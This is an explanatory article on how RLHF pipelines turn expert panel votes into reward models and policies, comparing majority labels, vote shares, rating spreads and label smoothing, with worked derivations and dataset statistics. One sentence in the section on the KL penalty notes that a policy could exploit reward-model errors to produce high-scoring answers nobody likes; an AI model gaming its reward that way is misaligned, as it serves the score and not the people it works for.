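# Soft-label and distributional reward models for preserving expert disagreement

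## How a panel's votes become a reward and then a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to adapt a language model to what people want. People compare answers written by language models. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts as a numerical score. The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well.

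People who judge the same pair of answers often disagree. The standard practice is to train on the majority vote (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, 2025). Several newer methods try to preserve more of the disagreement. Some train the reward model on the share of votes each answer received. Distributional reward models output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number, and reward ensembles combine several reward models whose scores split roughly as the votes did. With any of these methods, the learned spread may not match the real disagreement, or the policy may train on an accurate spread and make no use of it.

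The problem is most serious when the judges are experts, because a minority of specialists may know something the majority missed. But most of the evidence comes from crowdworkers and contractors, and "expert" in this literature can mean anyone from a practising physician to a person with a degree in a related subject.

### The panel votes

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, which starts with a model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations. Developers then collect prompts, often real requests that users typed into a chatbot, and generate at least two responses to each. A panel, a group of people who each judge the same item, compares the responses. Some developers ask the judges which response they prefer and by how much, while others ask them to rate each response separately and subtract one rating from another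 to get the preference.

In a hypothetical case, a clinician asks an AI system how to manage a patient with borderline test results. Answer A recommends starting a drug now, and answer B recommends repeating the test first. Ten specialists read both answers. Seven prefer A and three prefer B.

The invented 7-to-3 split is a good deal more contested than the typical answer in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), though the comparison is rough. Ten physicians in that study graded the correctness of five models' answers on a core set of 200 items, and any two physicians agreed about 84% of the time on average. In a panel that splits 7 to 3, only 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. But the physicians were grading correctness, and a choice between two defensible answers could easily divide them more. Their agreement also depended heavily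 on what they were asked to judge. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.60 for correctness and 0.21 for the difficulty of the questions.

### Votes become labels

A hard label records only the winner, here A. A soft label records the vote share, the fraction of the panel that prefers one of the two responses, here 0.7 for A. When judges give ratings, a soft label can also hold the full distribution of ratings. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines the true vote share as the probability that a judge drawn at random from the whole population prefers the first response, given the prompt. The panel's 0.7 is an estimate of that probability from ten judges.

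Merging the votes into a hard label can erase the split. A 7 to 3 vote produces the same hard label as a 10 to 0 or 6 to 4 vote, so later training on that label can't distinguish them.

Merging can also happen before anyone counts a majority. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset released by NVIDIA, in which three to five judges scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team then kept the three scores that agreed most with each other. If three judges give −2 and two give 2, this rule keeps the three matching scores, and a 3-to-2 split enters the dataset as a unanimous verdict. The team also dropped any pair whose three closest scores differed by more than 2, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that judges had missed something important.

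Even researchers who want soft labels have to make choices that change them, so two papers can start from the same votes and train on different vote shares. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, count a "tie" vote as half a vote for each side, then discard every pair that comes out exactly even, though these are the pairs with the closest votes. Halpern and colleagues leave out "tie" votes in one of the same datasets but keep the evenly split pairs.

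### Labels become a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, $r$. To connect scores with votes, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance, and a margin of 3 gives A about 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

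With a hard label, the loss for a pair that A won is $-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it doesn't hold the predicted probability at 70%. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, points out that fitting such labels without restraint could in theory push the margin towards infinity. In practice, neural networks give similar responses similar scores, which keeps the margins finite and preserves some information about preference strength. *ResponseRank* describes that information as weak and often noisy.

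Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on merged helpfulness ratings, using a five-point scale, and measured the gap it predicted between the better and the worse response. The gap was nearly as large for pairs that divided the judges as for pairs that didn't. It averaged 1.57 points where no judge had rejected the majority's choice, and 1.34 where some judges strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other.

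Fitting the reward model can therefore also lose the split between experts, and keeping the vote share only partly prevents this. With a soft label of 0.7, the best margin for the clinical pair is 0.85, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.7. But a Bradley–Terry model represents the comparison only by its margin. As Fang and colleagues put it, disagreement can show up only as a smaller margin, and the model would also assign a small margin to two answers of nearly equal quality. The formula assumes a single underlying reward that every judge perceives with some noise. Halpern and colleagues object that this treats judges as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system", a reading on which the three specialists who chose B made a measurement error.

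### The reward model trains the policy

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

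Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model the policy started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

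The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fang and colleagues used 0.02 in their policy training.

Developers add the penalty because reward models make mistakes. A policy that maximized only the learned score could exploit those mistakes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and produce responses that score well but that nobody likes. In many implementations, the algorithm gives the reward once, at the end of the response, but applies the penalty at each token (a word fragment the model uses to build its text).

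The policy's training objective does not include the vote share. Even if every earlier step has worked and the reward model scores A exactly 0.85 above B, the policy still earns more reward each time it gives answer A, whoever is asking. Only the KL penalty counters this, and it pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose answers have no particular connection to the views of the three specialists who wanted the test repeated. How far the policy moves towards A depends on $\beta$ and on the starting model. Policy training can therefore discard a split that both the labels and the reward model had preserved. Halpern and colleagues call the result preference collapse, in which majority views grow stronger and responses become less varied.

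### Who the judges were

Research on this problem needs data that records each verdict when several judges assess the same item. Four public datasets supply much of this data.

| Dataset | Size | Judges per item | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | about 10,000 pairs | 4 | two ordinary crowdworkers and two people whom the dataset classes as experts |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs before filtering | 3–5 | US-based contractors without coding expertise |
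| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs after filtering | 3–5 | contractors, with entry requirements for most subjects |
| PersonalLLM | 10,402 prompts, 8 responses each | 10 | reward models; no people |

MultiPref comes closest to testing expert disagreement, but it is still a limited test. *ResponseRank* describes MultiPref's experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Zhang and colleagues report that the project recruited its judges through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and used information about their education to determine expertise. They report 189 judges, while *ResponseRank* reports 227. A four-person panel with two such experts can show whether those two agree, but it gives little evidence of how a profession divides.

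For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 judges through the data-labelling company Scale AI. The judges were fluent in English but lacked coding expertise, so the team removed prompts in other languages and prompts that contained code. The results are therefore not evidence about experts. Few of the judges rated the same sets of items, so it is also hard to see whether the same groups of people agree from one item to the next.

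Judges for parts of HelpSteer3-Preference have a better claim to expertise. Those judging STEM items needed a degree in a relevant subject, those judging code needed work experience in software engineering, and those judging multilingual items needed fluency in the language. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. STEM and code items make up about a third of the dataset. The largest portion, 46%, consists of general requests, for which judges had to meet lower requirements.

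*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users. The team had ten existing reward models each score eight good responses to every prompt, then created the users by mixing the ten scores in different proportions. The most popular response won a majority of these users on only about half of the prompts. However, the team had selected prompts and responses expected to divide opinion, and does not claim to depict human behaviour accurately. When researchers turn the ten scores into ten "votes", the vote share describes disagreement among reward models. A method that reproduces this share passes a useful technical test, but the result is not evidence about people.

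### How often judges disagree

The best available counts of disagreement among human judges come from Zhang and colleagues, who released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and restored the HelpSteer2 items that the original team had removed for high disagreement. They class a pair as diverging if the judges disagree about which response is better and at least one has a significant preference. HelpSteer2's judges rated each response separately, so a difference of one point between a judge's two ratings counts as a slight preference, and two or more as a significant one.

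By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Under a stricter definition, which requires some judges to significantly prefer one response and others to significantly prefer the other, the figures are 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 therefore has fewer divergent pairs, but well over half of them meet the stricter definition, compared with a bit more than a quarter in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in taste and unclear prompts, and less of it to error.

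These rates depend on the size of the panel. If 70% of a large population prefers A, then four judges drawn at random will all choose A about 24% of the time, and the item will look uncontroversial. Ten judges would all choose A less than 3% of the time. Small panels therefore miss many real divisions. Careless votes, by contrast, create splits where no considered disagreement exists, and with three to five judges per item it is hard to tell how far the two errors offset each other.

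Filtering has a larger effect than either. Wang and colleagues tracked agreement on helpfulness as they built HelpSteer2, using a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Clearer guidelines, removing judges who often disagreed with others, and keeping only the three closest ratings raised agreement from 0.47 to 0.71. Dropping the items on which ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples, raised it to 0.79. They acknowledged that some of the disagreements they removed could have been honest differences of preference. HelpSteer3-Preference, with similar filtering, reports 0.89. High agreement in a published dataset may mean that the judges agreed or that disagreements were removed before any model was trained on it.

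## Four things that "spread of judgments" can mean

A reward model can preserve one kind of spread and lose another. At least four different things go by that name:

- The vote share on a pair is the split between A and B, such as 7 to 3.
- The rating spread of a single response is how widely the panel's scores for it vary.
- The pattern of camps is the tendency of the same experts to side together from one case to the next.
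- Model uncertainty is the reward model's own ignorance about a case, which comes from having too little training data like it.

Vote shares, rating spreads and camps describe disagreement among people, which does not shrink as the training data grow. Model uncertainty is a property of the reward model, and it does shrink with more data. Three small invented cases show how easily these quantities can differ.

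### A strict and a lenient grader

Two graders score answers A and B from 1 to 5. The strict grader gives A a 2 and B a 1, and the lenient grader gives A a 4 and B a 3. The two ratings for each answer differ by two points, which is a lot on this scale. But both graders rate A one point higher than B, so the vote share for A is 100%.

Anyone who treats the two answers separately will misjudge the pair. Pick one of A's ratings at random and one of B's, and B comes out ahead a quarter of the time (3 against 2), though neither grader prefers it. The error comes from ignoring that each grader's two ratings move together:

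$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A - r_B) = \mathrm{Var}(r_A) + \mathrm{Var}(r_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B) = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$$

Real specialists can behave much like this. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied six specialists who each had at least ten years' experience with a disease that damages the eyes of premature babies. The specialists agreed poorly when they sorted images into three diagnostic categories, with an average weighted kappa of 0.27, but when they compared images two at a time, their rankings of severity had an average correlation of 0.84. *SmartPlus*, a later paper on automating the diagnosis, attributes the variability mainly to experts drawing the line between categories at different points. Judging an AI system's advice is a different task from judging a retinal photograph, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

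In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written answers to invented mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. The most lenient psychiatrist averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. The gap was widest on the scale for how clearly an answer set out the limits of AI, where their averages were 3.82 and 2.13. Krippendorff's alpha on that scale was −0.203, which the team interpreted as systematic disagreement, with less agreement than chance would produce.

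The two invented graders agree completely about the pair, yet their alpha is −0.20. A constant gap between graders alone can push alpha below zero, so the psychiatrists' negative alpha does not show that they preferred opposite answers. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on that scale, and would have rated two randomly drawn answers the same about 85% of the time. Across all eight scales, though, the strictest psychiatrist gave a higher score than the most lenient one in 15% of comparisons, so a fixed difference in strictness does not fully explain their disagreement.

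Strictness matters far less in a larger set of medical judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians on whether AI answers met written criteria. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The two results may differ partly because yes-or-no verdicts leave less room for personal style than a five-point scale, and partly because one strict judge has a large effect on a panel of three.

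### Two ways to split 5 to 5

Suppose ten specialists split 5 to 5 between A and B. The answers may be interchangeable, so that each specialist, made to choose, picked more or less at random. Or five specialists may think A would harm the patient, while the other five think B would. In both cases, the vote share is 0.5 and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry margin is 0. The policy can safely give either answer in the first case, but in the second, half the panel will consider its answer dangerous whichever it picks.

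Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, wrote down why comparisons lose this difference. Their term "hidden context" covers anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model. If $u(a,z)$ is the value of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$, the probability that A wins is

$$p(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(A,B,z)\big], \qquad O(A,B,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(A,z) > u(B,z) \\ 1/2 & \text{if } u(A,z) = u(B,z) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

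The hidden context $z$ can stand for the judge's identity or for random error in the judge's assessment. Both enter the formula in the same way, so either can produce a vote share of 0.5. The formula also ignores how much better one answer is. A specialist who thinks B could kill the patient and a specialist who finds B slightly wordy each contribute a 1.

Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer recovers some of this. On a scale from −3 to 3, interchangeable answers should get scores between −1 and 1, while the two alarmed halves of the panel would give −3 and 3. The average score is 0 in both cases, but the average squared score is at most 1 for the interchangeable answers and 9 for the dangerous ones. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' definition of a diverging pair excludes splits made up entirely of slight preferences.

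Separate ratings of each answer may not show how many specialists prefer one answer to the other unless it is known which ratings came from the same person. If five specialists give A a 5 and B a 1, and another five do the reverse, each answer receives five 5s and five 1s. Each answer would receive the same ratings if five lenient specialists gave both answers a 5 and five strict ones gave both a 1, but nobody on that second panel prefers either answer.

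### Two schools or coin flips

In the last case, ten specialists answer ten questions and split 5 to 5 on every one. They might belong to two schools of thought, say one that favours early treatment and one that favours waiting, with the same five people on each side every time. Or the five people on each side might vary at random from question to question.

Every vote share is 0.5 in both versions. Average agreement is also the same, because 20 of the 45 pairs of specialists (44%) agree on any question. Krippendorff's alpha is the same too, because it ignores who gave which verdict.

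The two cases differ in who agrees with whom. With two schools, 20 pairs of specialists agree on all ten questions and 25 pairs agree on none. With coin flips, about 80% of pairs would agree on between three and six questions, and the chance that a given pair agrees on all ten is about 3 in 10,000. So researchers can look for camps only if they know who gave each verdict and the same people judged many of the same cases.

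A reward model can also predict every overall vote share correctly and still be wrong about what each group prefers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two equal-sized groups, which prefer an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

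There is little evidence of stable views among real experts. In the HealthBench data, 81.8% of the variance remained after Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for physicians' leniency and differences between the criteria. They divide this remainder, using a scheme from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, into pattern noise, which is a person's consistent reactions to particular cases, and occasion noise, which is the variation in one person's verdicts on the same case from day to day. A camp would be a pattern that several people share, and coin flips would be occasion noise.

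No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so stable views can't be separated from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier research in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time, and suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of the remainder. When they allowed for each physician interpreting each criterion differently, this accounted for about half of the variance they had previously assigned to the criteria, which is one hint of stable views.

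Jafari and colleagues also interviewed the psychiatrists after the rating. The most lenient said they always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about empathy and practical next steps, believing that a cold answer drives people away. The strictest stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for setting limits only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI.

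That last rule fits the long run of 2s, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for them. However, people can give neater reasons afterwards than the ones they acted on. We also can't conclude from three psychiatrists with three outlooks that there are three camps, because nobody knows how many of their colleagues would agree with each.

### What the reward model doesn't know

A reward model that gives A a 50% chance of winning may have learned that people split evenly on such pairs, or it may have learned nothing useful about them. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers read the same predicted probability in both ways and test it differently. To test the model's confidence, researchers check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, averaged over many cases. Those studying human disagreement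 compare the prediction for each case with the votes on that case.

A model can pass the confidence test without matching how judges split on each pair. If all judges prefer the first response in seven of ten pairs and the second in the other three, a model that always gives the first response a 70% chance is right exactly as often as its confidence implies. But the judges are unanimous on every pair, so the 0.7 reflects only the model's inability to tell the two kinds of pairs apart, which more training data could correct.

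Collecting more votes makes the estimated vote share more precise, but it does not make a divided population agree. If a large population splits evenly on a pair, the standard error of the estimate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 0.16 with ten votes and 0.016 with a thousand. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data could remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain aleatoric. How much remains depends on the model's inputs. If a reward model's inputs included which of the two schools a specialist belonged to, the model could predict that specialist's vote with certainty.

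Ordinary training produces one set of predictions without estimating how wrong they might be. Baan and colleagues would use the predicted distribution only for human disagreement and measure the model's uncertainty separately, such as with a component that predicts errors or with an ensemble. The members of an ensemble used this way should differ where training data are scarce. An ensemble meant to represent expert disagreement also produces a range of scores, but its members should differ where experts do.

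### What each label format records

The cases above determine what a developer can recover from stored labels.

| Label format | Vote share on a pair | Rating spread of one response | Camps across cases | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Only which side won | No | No | No |
| Vote share | Yes | No | No | No |
| Individual ratings, without identities | Only within limits | Yes | No | No |
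| Ratings with judge identities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the same judges share many cases | No |

Anonymous ratings only set limits on the vote share. The strict and lenient graders gave A scores of 2 and 4, and B scores of 1 and 3. The vote is unanimous if the person who gave A the 2 also gave B the 1, but tied if that person gave B the 3. No label format reveals model uncertainty, because that uncertainty depends on the reward model and on how much of the training data resembles the case being judged. Recording the number of votes only helps estimate the sampling error in each share.

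Judge identities are therefore the most valuable thing to keep. Researchers can always discard them later, but they can't recover individual judges' labels from a distribution alone. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task on learning from disagreement, has one part in which teams predict the distribution of labels for each item and another in which they predict which label a particular annotator chose. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them into distributions, with competitive results.

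### Why the judges disagreed

Even complete records may not reveal whether judges disagreed because they held different views or because some made mistakes. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen pairs on which judges disagreed from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The judges for these datasets were crowdworkers and contractors.

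| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
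| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts written to elicit harmful answers, and disputes over safety and how to refuse are common there but absent from the HelpSteer2 figures.

Three authors coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the scheme. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The coders applied the scheme far more consistently than they would have by chance, but they often differed about why the judges had disagreed on a given pair.

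Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, so they think most disagreement comes from preferences rather than error. For example, one person may want a thorough answer and another a short one, without either being mistaken.

The coding supports the weaker claim that most diverging pairs contain something on which sensible people could differ. The "Errors" class covers flaws in the responses, which judges may miss or weigh differently. The scheme has no category for judges who misread the prompt or clicked carelessly, so the coders could not have recorded much judge error, however common it was. They also looked only at diverging pairs. Responses to the same prompt usually differ somewhat in length or layout, so it is hard to say how many splits these differences caused without knowing how often they also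 occur in unanimous pairs. Sample size is a lesser problem. With 100 pairs, a figure of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

HealthBench, where the judges are physicians, allows a better test of one of the causes. In a separate consensus process, physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which raised questions that medicine has not settled. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where it had neither problem. Where the only uncertainty was medical, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as for prompts with no uncertainty.

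Unlike the coding of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, this comparison has a baseline, and it supports the view that unclear prompts divide judges. However, the markings explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some expert splits may still come more from an unclear question than from differences between the experts. When seven specialists want to start a drug and three want to repeat the test, the three may be picturing a different patient because the prompt omits details. A reward model that learned the 7-to-3 split perfectly would then partly be preserving the effect of that omission.

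## Training on vote shares instead of the majority label

The simplest way to preserve a panel's split is to change only the training label. Each response still gets one score, and the Bradley–Terry formula still converts the difference between two scores into a probability. But the target for the clinical pair is now 0.7, the share of specialists who chose A, instead of 1.

### The soft-label loss

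Let $m = r_A - r_B$ be the reward margin and $p$ the vote share for A. The soft-label loss is the cross-entropy between the vote share and the model's prediction, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the votes:

$$L(m) = -p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

When $p = 1$, this is the hard-label loss. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$ and the derivative of $\log\sigma(-m)$ is $-\sigma(m)$, so

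$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -p\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) + (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

The gradient is the predicted share minus the actual share. Training widens the margin when the model underestimates support for A and narrows it when the model overestimates that support. The second derivative, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, is always positive, so there is only one place to stop:

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

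For a 7-to-3 vote, the gradient reaches zero at a margin of log(7/3), or 0.85. For a 6-to-4 vote the margin is 0.41, and for a 9-to-1 vote it is 2.20. A hard label replaces the vote share $p$ with 1, so the gradient becomes $\sigma(m) - 1$, which never reaches zero. It is −0.30 at a margin of 0.85 and still −0.05 at a margin of 3, so training keeps increasing the margin. A unanimous vote has the same effect under either kind of label, because its vote share is 1.

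Developers can reach the same optimum without calculating any shares. They enter the clinical pair ten times, seven times with A as the winner and three times with B. The total loss is $-7\log\sigma(m) - 3\log\sigma(-m)$, which is ten times the soft-label loss and has its minimum in the same place. The split disappears only when someone merges the votes. (A pair with ten judges does count ten times as much as a pair with one, unless the developers reweight it.)

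Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove more generally that any labels that equal the population's vote share on average have the same expected loss. Labels from one randomly chosen judge per pair are therefore noisy but match the vote share on average, while majority labels from a large panel do not match it.

### When the panel is small

Vote shares from small panels are poor estimates. Suppose 70% of all specialists prefer A, and three of them judge the pair.

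| Votes for A | Chance | Vote share | Best margin | Smoothed share | Best margin after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 1 | unlimited | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 2.7% | 0 | unlimited, towards B | 0.2 | −1.39 |

A three-person panel is unanimous in 37% of cases, which makes the soft label identical to the hard label. In another 19%, the panel favours B by 2 to 1. The closest its label can get to the true vote share is 0.67.

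These labels are still right on average. If the training data contain many similar pairs and the reward model treats them alike, the errors cancel out and the margin settles near 0.85. If the model is large enough to memorise each pair, it learns the sampling errors instead.

One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side before calculating the share, so that $k$ votes out of $N$ become $(k+1)/(N+2)$. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses this formula to score classifiers of anti-immigrant content on TikTok, where three to six people had labelled each item. The last two columns of the table show the results for the three specialists. Every margin is finite, and the correction shrinks as panels grow, with a 10-to-0 vote becoming 0.92. But the average label falls from 0.7 to 0.62, so the formula removes some random error but biases labels towards an even split.

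The number of judges needed depends on the purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on random subsets of the votes in ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Compared with majority labels, ten votes per item gave 87–95% of the improvement in KL divergence (here, the distance between the judges' distribution and the predicted one) that 100 votes gave. Ranking the items by how much people disagreed about them took 20 to 50 votes per item. Kohli expects the thresholds to differ in other tasks, but the human preference datasets described earlier have only three to five judges per pair.

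### Sampling votes during training

With few votes, it may be better to show the model one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested this in *Same Target, Different Basins* using CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 10,000 small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories. They drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and trained image classifiers on them. Some classifiers received the vote shares as soft labels. Others received one vote per image on each pass through the data, either drawn at random or taken in turn.

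Training on single votes gave a lower error than training on soft labels in all 12 comparisons. With ten votes per image, the cross-entropy on new images was 0.579 for soft labels, 0.549 for random draws and 0.537 for votes taken in turn. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with only five runs per setting, no single comparison could be statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons, even if all five runs agreed. When the classifiers had every vote, random draws and soft labels performed about the same (0.505 and 0.510), and majority labels were far worse, at 0.728.

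Since both methods have the same expected loss, any difference must come from noise during training. For a pair of responses, a single vote gives a gradient of $\sigma(m)-1$ or $\sigma(m)$. The average is $\sigma(m)-p$, the same as with a soft label, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.21 for a 7-to-3 split and zero for a unanimous vote, so the noise is greatest on items that divide people. This noise may stop the network from memorising a misleading small sample. Consistent with this, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found larger gains on images where the few sampled votes were furthest from the full distribution.

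Sampling labels from a panel's votes cannot help when a small panel happens to be unanimous, because every draw returns the same verdict. With a true share of 70%, three judges will be unanimous on 37% of pairs.

### Labels that resemble vote shares

Several other techniques also replace the hard label with something gentler, and it is easy to confuse them with training on vote shares.

Label smoothing moves every hard label a fixed distance towards an even split. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the winner of any pair gets a target of 0.95 and a best margin of 2.94, whether the vote was 10 to 0 or 6 to 4. This keeps the best margin finite and needs no extra judges, but the smoothed labels contain no information about which pairs are contested.

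Kohli measured the effect of that omission, in part by testing whether a classifier's predictions were more spread out on the items where people's votes were more spread out. The correlation was 0.487 with majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.643 with vote shares, so smoothing was essentially no better than majority labels at identifying contested items. It did much better on KL divergence, where the best setting closed more than half of the gap between majority labels and vote shares. The heaviest smoothing had a lower error than vote shares on the most contested third of items (0.143 against 0.167), but more than twice the error on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

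Much of the apparent benefit of soft labels can thus come from lower confidence in general. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, shows this with temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's outputs by one number. Both the model and that number were fitted using only majority labels, yet scaling cut the error against the annotators' label distribution from 0.294 to 0.182, about half of the gap. Temperature scaling helped little in Kohli's experiment because the model trained on majority labels was not very overconfident. In a reward model, dividing every margin by the same number would not change their order, so a contested pair with a large margin would still look clearer than an uncontested pair with a small one.

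Ordinal labels record how strongly one judge prefers a response. Liu and colleagues propose telling judges that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response, and then using 0.75 in the soft-label loss. Their theory assumes that judges' labels correctly estimate the population's vote share on average. This is a strong assumption because strength of preference and vote share are different quantities. If all ten specialists find A slightly better, the vote share for A is 1, but their labels are converted to 0.75. The suggested instructions would fix this only if specialists could predict how their colleagues would vote.

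Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test that assumption, because a large reward model supplied all the labels. But they show that finer labels can help when it holds. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two-way labels to 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five, and 81.9% with the exact simulated shares.

A second experiment varied how many of the training pairs were ties. When every pair had a winner, a small Gemma model had an average cross-entropy of 6.48 against the simulated shares. The loss formula implies that the average margin was at least 5.8, which corresponds to more than 99% confidence. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the cross-entropy fell to 0.60. When all the pairs were ties, the model learned nothing useful, because it could fit the data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

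Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the hard label and add a margin term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - c\big), \qquad c = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here $k$ of $n$ votes favour one response, so $c$ is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for 7 to 3 and 0 for a tie. The term makes training push harder on pairs where the votes agree, but training still pushes at every margin because the gradient is always negative. $c$ also doesn't depend on which response the votes favoured, so if the original judge chose B and all the extra votes go to A, $c$ is 1 and training pushes hardest towards B.

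A Llama model generated the extra votes in that study, ten per pair. The test set had 150 pairs, and three people estimated how ten others would split on each. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and those estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers and hardly changed on the rest. It fell on two of the six source datasets, but with only 25 pairs from each, those results are weak evidence.

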